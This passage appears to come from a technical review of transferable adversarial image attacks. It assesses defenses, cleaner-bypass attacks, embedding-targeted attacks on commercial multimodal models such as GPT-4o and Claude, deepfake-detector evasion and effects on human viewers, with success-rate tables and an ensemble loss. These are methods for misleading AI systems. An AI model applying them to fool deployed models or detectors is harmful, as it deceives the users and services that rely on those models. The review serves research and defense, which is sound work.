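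The worst-case figures cover all 24 public models, although PubDef trains against only three or four. Its accuracy against the other 20 or 21 is at least as high as the table shows, which supports Sitawarin and colleagues' claim that the defense generalizes to new surrogates. But those models weren't entirely new to the team, which measured transfer from every public model when choosing the training set and swapped in a more damaging one for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They made no swap for CIFAR-10, so the 88.6% accuracy on that dataset is better evidence of generalization.

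Each of these attacks uses one surrogate, so the figures don't show how well PubDef would resist attacks that use an ensemble loss. The assumptions also exclude attackers who fine-tune their surrogates, as DRA and LGV do. Many attackers could do this, and DRA was the most successful of the benchmark attacks above against the adversarially trained victim.

### Hiding whether there is a defense

Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows about the defense. Fenaux and colleagues ask what a defender gains by keeping the defense secret. In their game, the defender deploys either an ordinary or a defended network, and the attacker chooses either kind as a surrogate. The table gives the victims' average error (in per cent) on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, a relative of VMI-FGSM.

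| Surrogate | Ordinary victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 34.8 | 36.4 |

If the defender announces that it uses a defended network, the attacker trains its examples on a defended surrogate and causes an error rate of 36.4%. If the defender keeps its choice secret, it can deploy an ordinary network 21.5% of the time and a defended one otherwise. The attacker then causes 36.1% errors with either surrogate, so secrecy lowers the error rate by about a third of a percentage point.

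Transparency reduced security in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the attack, the reduction was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security, but the harm in their results seems very small.

Even that small benefit from secrecy depends on counting the errors that networks make without an attack. On ImageNet, the ordinary networks are about 4 points more accurate than the defended ones when there is no attack. With a defended surrogate, VNI-FGSM adds 10.6 points of error to the ordinary networks and 8.1 to the defended ones. With an ordinary surrogate, it adds 33.9 points to the ordinary networks and 1.7 to the defended ones. If we count only these added errors, the defended networks do better in both cases, so secrecy doesn't help against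 this attack.

The attacker's choice of surrogate matters more. Letting the attacker in the game use defended surrogates as well as ordinary ones raised the expected error by 4.2 points on ImageNet and 12.6 on CIFAR-10. An ensemble loss could combine both kinds, but the game doesn't include that option.

### Do similar defenses fail together?

If similar defenses share weaknesses, an attacker could use a public defense as the surrogate for a private one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the benchmark, tested this with one surrogate at a time in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They argue that the usual untargeted test at 16/255 overstates transfer, because such a large change may damage the picture enough to confuse any network.

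Success depends heavily on the budget. OPS examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks 71.9% of the time at 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255. Targeted OPS attacks at 16/255 succeeded 11.7% of the time. But smaller budgets and chosen targets also make genuine transfer harder, so these drops aren't evidence that damage to the picture caused the earlier success. In the same test at 16/255, plain iterated examples from ResNet-50 fooled the other networks only 6.2% of the time, so a change of that size does little harm unless it has the right direction.

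Their rule of testing only pictures that every system classifies correctly is easier to defend because it excludes ordinary errors. Under this rule, with a budget of 4/255, seven attacks crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained one 0.4% to 2.2% of the time. OPS reached 2.2%, compared with 60.9% on the benchmark's adversarially trained victim. The smaller budget and the exclusion of ordinary errors probably account for much of that gap.

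Adversarially trained networks share some weaknesses, but examples built on one rarely fool another. Plain iterated attacks between four such networks, all with different architectures, succeeded 5.8% of the time on average. Examples built on the other three fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 about 7% of the time, far more often than the 0.4% for the same attack built on an ordinary ResNet-50.

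Defenses that clean the picture do much worse. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked a classifier through DDIM, a diffusion-based cleaner with only three denoising steps, which makes its gradient practical to compute. At each step of the attack, they averaged the loss over five random runs so that the example didn't depend on one draw of the noise. The table compares their untargeted success rates (in per cent) at 4/255 with those of an attack that ignores the cleaner and one that uses a simple averaging filter as the surrogate cleaner.

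| Cleaner used by the victim | Attack ignores the cleaner | Surrogate: averaging filter | Surrogate: DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 19.4 | 35.8 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 7.4 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 5.0 | 8.8 | 58.0 |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 6.2 | 13.2 | 91.2 |

The reported average for DDIM is 80.4%, which includes a victim with no cleaner. The average over the eight cleaners alone is 79.5%. Despite the stated rule, these rates include some ordinary error, because 13% of the unaltered pictures are misclassified when the averaging filter is used. That error is too small to explain the DDIM attack's success.

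A more serious limitation is that the surrogate and the victim use the same ResNet-50 classifier. The team did this to isolate the effect of the cleaners, and the poor results with the averaging filter show that a shared classifier isn't enough for the attack to succeed. But an attacker in the zero-knowledge setting wouldn't have the victim's classifier, so the attack's success rate would probably be lower.

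The team also offers maps of each defense's sensitive pixels as evidence of shared weaknesses. For cleaners, a pixel value gets $+1$ if the output remains sensitive to small changes there, $-1$ if the cleaner shifts it in a consistent direction, and 0 if the cleaner removes the change. The maps for every pair of cleaners had a positive cosine similarity. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated maps can also have a positive similarity if both contain mostly the same value. If each map had $+1$ in a random 80% of places and $-1$ elsewhere, the expected similarity would be 0.36.

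The success rates are more informative, and they are evidence against defenses that switch between cleaners at random. If a victim with this classifier chose among the eight cleaners with equal probability for each picture, the DDIM attack would still succeed 79.5% of the time on average.

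## Do the examples fool systems other than image classifiers?

Most of the victim models so far choose one label from a fixed list. A multimodal language model such as GPT-4o takes a picture and a question and answers in words, so the attacker has no label score to raise or lower. These models usually begin with an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content. The language part works from this embedding, so an attacker who changes the embedding can change the description without knowing anything about the language part.

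### From labels to embeddings

The surrogates for these attacks are usually CLIP encoders. Since CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, it gives similar embeddings to pictures of similar things. The attacker chooses a target picture, say of a cat, and alters the original until the surrogates represent both in much the same way. In *Scaling Laws*, Liu and colleagues do this with $T$ encoders by minimizing an average loss, typically

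$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\Big[1-\cos\big(f_j(x^{adv}),\, f_j(x_{tar})\big)\Big],$$

where $f_j(x)$ is encoder $j$'s embedding of picture $x$ and $x_{tar}$ is the target picture.

Because this ensemble loss averages the surrogates' separate losses, it gives more weight to encoders that are not yet fooled, though only mildly. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings, each separate loss falls at a rate of $\sin\theta$ as the angle narrows. That rate is 0.44 for an encoder whose cosine has reached 0.9, and 0.98 for one whose cosine is still 0.2. The second encoder therefore gets about twice the weight of the first, compared with ten times in the earlier cross-entropy example.

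### Over 90% on GPT-4o

Liu and colleagues used 12 public encoders, nearly all of them vision transformers, and altered 100 photographs towards each of five targets. They asked six commercial models to describe the altered photographs, then asked GPT-4 whether each description mentioned the target. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that did for each target at a budget of 16/255, and the average over the five targets at both budgets.

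| Victim | Cat | Bird | Ship | Deer | Car | Average, 16/255 | Average, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 | 97 | 91 | 89 | 52 | 86 | 47 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99 | 97 | 92 | 86 | 55 | 86 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91 | 80 | 79 | 74 | 42 | 73 | 38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92 | 83 | 82 | 82 | 50 | 78 | 32 |
| Hunyuan | 95 | 95 | 90 | 88 | 53 | 84 | 47 |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 98 | 97 | 91 | 92 | 54 | 86 | 58 |

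The paper's summary claims success rates of over 90% on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo and over 80% on the other commercial models, but those rates hold only for the easier targets. The average success rate is below 90% on every model, the rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeds 80% only for cats, and the attack towards "car" succeeds about half the time.

The judging was also lenient, since any mention of the target counted as a success. Liu and colleagues have a stricter measure that rejects an example if the description also mentions noise, poor quality or editing. At 8/255, the success rate under this measure was above 30% for most targets, and they put the difference between the two measures at about 10%. They report no strict results at 16/255, where there is more visible noise for a description to mention.

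Ordinary classifiers were weaker surrogates. Liu and colleagues also tested the examples built on up to 64 ImageNet classifiers, with perturbations of up to 8/255, on three open multimodal models. Success still grew with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, but it was lower on every multimodal model than on image classifiers, and very low with small ensembles. They attribute the lower success to multimodal training, which they think produces more robust representations.

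Another possible reason is that classifiers are the wrong surrogates for these victims. Many multimodal models process images with an encoder like CLIP, and the targeted examples that Springer and colleagues made with an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never worked on CLIP.

### Newer models

All of those commercial models date from 2024 or earlier. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models from the same companies. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) added tests on five newer models in August 2026.

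The two papers share an author and follow nearly the same procedure. Each pairs 1,000 photographs with 1,000 randomly chosen target pictures, allows perturbations of up to 16/255, and runs 300 steps. The surrogates are three CLIP encoders, the vision-only encoder DINOv2, and InternVL3-1B, a small multimodal model. The victim describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.5 or more counts as a success.

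The table shows success rates (in per cent) for two existing attacks, M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack, and for each paper's new attack. The results for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 come from Jia and colleagues, and the rest from Wang, Ma and colleagues.

| Victim | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | The paper's new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.9 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 60.8 |
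| GPT-5.6 (average of three versions) | 28.8 | 28.8 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.0 | 72.9 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 43.8 | 62.5 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 64.5 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Claude 4.7 | 70.2 | 72.4 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |

MPCAttack's success rate fell from 88% on GPT-4o to 29% on GPT-5.6, but barely changed between the oldest and newest Gemini and Claude models in the table. The newer attacks recover about half of the loss on GPT. The drop may have happened because OpenAI changed how its models process pictures, or because earlier attackers tuned their methods on GPT-4o, a common target, but we can't tell which from the success rates alone.

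The judge seems to award few successes by accident, since two older attacks, COA and AnyAttack, never scored above 1% on a commercial model under the same procedure. However, in Wang, Ma and colleagues' test, the judge is instructed to ignore fine details and look for the same main subject, so a success needn't be a close match.

Jia and colleagues chose three of their attack's settings by testing them on six commercial models, so the results on those six don't meet the zero-knowledge condition. The tuning probably raised success rates only slightly. For one setting, the number of groups into which the attack sorts an image's patches, the average success rate was 85.5% at the chosen value and 79% to 84% at the others. The five models in the August test were not used for this tuning, although they come from the same three companies.

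The 85.5% comes from only 100 pairs of pictures. On all 1,000 pairs, the same attack with the same settings succeeded 75.0% of the time on the same six models. MPCAttack and M-Attack-v2 also did about 10 points better on the 100 pairs, so those pairs must have been easier. *Scaling Laws* used 100 photographs throughout, so its success rates could be off by a similar amount.

The new attack also adjusts the weights of its surrogates. At each evaluation, it divides every encoder's alignment score by that encoder's previous score, then applies a softmax to these ratios to get the weights. If one of five encoders improves by 10% and the others stay the same, its weight rises only 8% above an equal share, so the weights probably stay close to equal most of the time. They change more when scores jump, but that can happen just because the attack has switched to a brighter or darker copy of the picture.

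Simple filters weaken the attack without stopping it. In the test with 100 pairs, JPEG compression lowered the new attack's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of a 3-by-3 neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%. The same filter cut MPCAttack's success rate from 69.0% to 38.2%. None of the attacks was designed to account for the filters, so an attacker who expected one could presumably do better.

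### How unfamiliar are these victims?

The companies don't publish their models' encoders, so these attacks formally count as zero-knowledge as long as the attacker doesn't tune on the victims. But the victims may resemble the surrogates more than the word "closed" suggests. Jia and colleagues note that many multimodal models use pretrained encoders such as CLIP. The attacker can also guess the right kind of surrogate much better than Liu, Chen and colleagues could in 2016, when they attacked Clarifai.com with ImageNet classifiers.

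Some of the open victims are known to be related to the surrogates. Both papers use InternVL3-1B as a surrogate and InternVL3-78B as a victim. This relationship doesn't guarantee that the victim is easy to fool. In Jia and colleagues' tests, an attack called M-Attack succeeded 44.0% of the time on InternVL3-78B, its lowest rate on the six open models.

An experiment by Wang, Ma and colleagues gives a hint about the commercial encoders. Their attack aligns the surrogates' final embedding and also the intermediate layers whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the ensemble's overall loss. In a test with 100 pairs, leaving out the intermediate layers lowered success from 69% to 36% on GPT-5.4, but only from 94% to 90% on LLaVA-1.6.

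LLaVA-1.6 has a CLIP encoder, which would explain why matching CLIP's final embedding is almost enough to fool it. GPT-5.4's encoder may resemble CLIP more at earlier layers than at the final one. Attacking earlier layers also made Zhang and colleagues' generators work better on victims with a different task. This evidence is indirect and comes from a small sample, but it suggests that GPT-5.4 is a less familiar victim than LLaVA.

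All these attacks change what the model sees. Images meant to make such models drop their safety training have transferred much less reliably.

### A deepfake detector

A deepfake detector labels a picture as either real or AI-generated, so an attack on a fake picture must make the detector label it real. The detector relies on faint traces of the generator, such as odd textures, instead of recognizable objects. Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, tested whether attacks built on convolutional detectors would fool detectors based on transformers.

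They used three convolutional surrogates (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B4) and two victims, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. According to their protocol, the attack never queries a victim while building or selecting an example. The test pictures were 713 low-quality and 693 high-quality fake faces. Before the attack, both victims were at least 97% accurate, so ordinary mistakes contribute little to the success rates below (in per cent).

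| Attack | ViT-B/16, low quality | Swin-B, low quality | ViT-B/16, high quality | Swin-B, high quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM on the ensemble | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| AutoAttack-PGD on the ensemble | 19.6 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 13.1 |
| ARMOR++ | 44.3 | 40.8 | 32.1 | 28.7 |

On low-quality pictures, the 95% interval for ARMOR++ on ViT-B/16 is 40.7% to 48.0%. MI-FGSM fooled each of the three surrogates on at least 98.9% of those pictures but almost never fooled a victim.

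The conditions favour ARMOR++ in two ways. The conventional attacks had a budget of 8/255, but ARMOR++ could raise its budget in steps up to 16/255 when it stopped making progress. Without this escalation, its success rate on ViT-B/16 fell to 37.4%, still almost twice AutoAttack-PGD's. It also ran the surrogate ensemble about 13,400 times per picture, compared with 300 for MI-FGSM and about 5,000 for AutoAttack-PGD.

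A more serious problem is that two of the similarity scores reported for ARMOR++ cannot describe the same examples. The scores compare altered pictures with the originals, and 1 means identical. The average is 0.98 on ResNet-50, where every example succeeded, and 0.69 for the 44.3% that fooled ViT-B/16. If the examples were the same, the other 55.7% would need an average of about 1.2, which is above the maximum. Korgialas and colleagues mention that they may have selected examples separately for each detector when measuring similarity. Doing this for the surrogates would be harmless, but doing it for the victims would contradict their no-query rule. They state that they never re-ranked examples after seeing a victim's answer, so they more likely did this only for the surrogates.

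Adding a third surrogate made little difference. ARMOR++ fooled ViT-B/16 42.1% of the time with only ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 and 44.3% of the time with all three surrogates, a gap within the margin of error.

The victims were also more similar to the surrogates than their architectures suggest, because all five detectors were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the same collection of real and fake faces. On 200 fakes from a different collection, the success rate on ViT-B/16 was 30.5%, but the surrogates and victims were the same as before. When the team adversarially trained ViT-B/16, the success rate on the original low-quality pictures fell to 19.8%.

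### People

The human visual system is the tested target least similar to the networks used to make the examples. Nobody can compute its gradient, and it differs from a convolutional network in structure and in how it learns. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, treated it as another unknown network and tried to fool it by transfer.

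The surrogates were ten convolutional networks of the Inception and ResNet types. A layer in front of each network blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the attack couldn't rely on details an observer would miss. The attack perturbed pictures towards the other class in a pair, such as cat and dog, with a budget of 32/255, twice the usual one.

Thirty-eight observers saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then a rapid series of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons. People made mistakes even on unaltered pictures because the exposure was so short, so a small influence could show up as extra errors. As a control, the team flipped the perturbation vertically before adding it, which kept its size and general appearance but meant it no longer matched the picture.

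Elsayed and colleagues also showed observers pictures that fit neither of the two available answers. For example, an observer might have to label an airplane perturbed towards "dog" as either a cat or a dog. Both answers are wrong, so damage to the airplane can't explain a preference for "dog". The researchers conclude that examples that transfer strongly between networks also influence hurried observers.

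Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report the size of the effect in an experiment with the same design, the same number of observers (38) and possibly the same data. People made more errors with the adversarial pictures than with the flipped controls, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval). Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, was 0.66, a moderate effect.

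Some of those errors may have had a simpler cause. A perturbation of this size can cover the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, and the flipped version may cover less important parts. People with unlimited time still misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls.

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions had the same obvious content, so participants couldn't use it to choose between them.

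| The two versions | Participants | Bias towards the version the networks favour (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed to look more or less like its own class | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Perturbed towards another class, or with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Perturbed towards two different other classes | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The bias, which would be zero under random guessing, grew with the budget and was above zero for every class tested. Partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, was 0.25 to 0.29, which is large by convention. Here it mainly reflects how consistent the bias was across participants, since most individual choices were close to random.

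The third comparison is the most informative because both versions carry a perturbation optimized to mislead networks. Damage to the picture therefore can't easily explain why people preferred the "sheep" version when asked about sheep and the "chair" version when asked about chairs. Pictures that biased people more also tended to bias a network more, even though that network wasn't used to build the examples.

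Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks respond to some of the same statistical patterns in natural pictures, and that the details of a network's architecture matter less. They also found that networks relying more on shape agreed better with people. This supports Ilyas and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples contain features that are useful for recognition, but counts against the claim that these features mean nothing to people.

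Researchers disagree about how closely people's judgements of adversarial images match those of networks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often anticipate a network's label for an adversarial image. Their images included television-like static and collages of features, which look much stranger than a slightly altered photograph. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) found only weak agreement, which dropped almost to chance when they controlled the choice of images and possible answers. They suggest that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label, people seldom agreed with it.

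In those experiments, people guessed a label for an odd image, while Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to compare two versions of an ordinary photograph. Comparison can detect a much weaker influence, so both results can be right. A faint pattern that determines a network's answer may influence a person's choice between two nearly identical pictures, yet have little effect on what the person says a picture shows.
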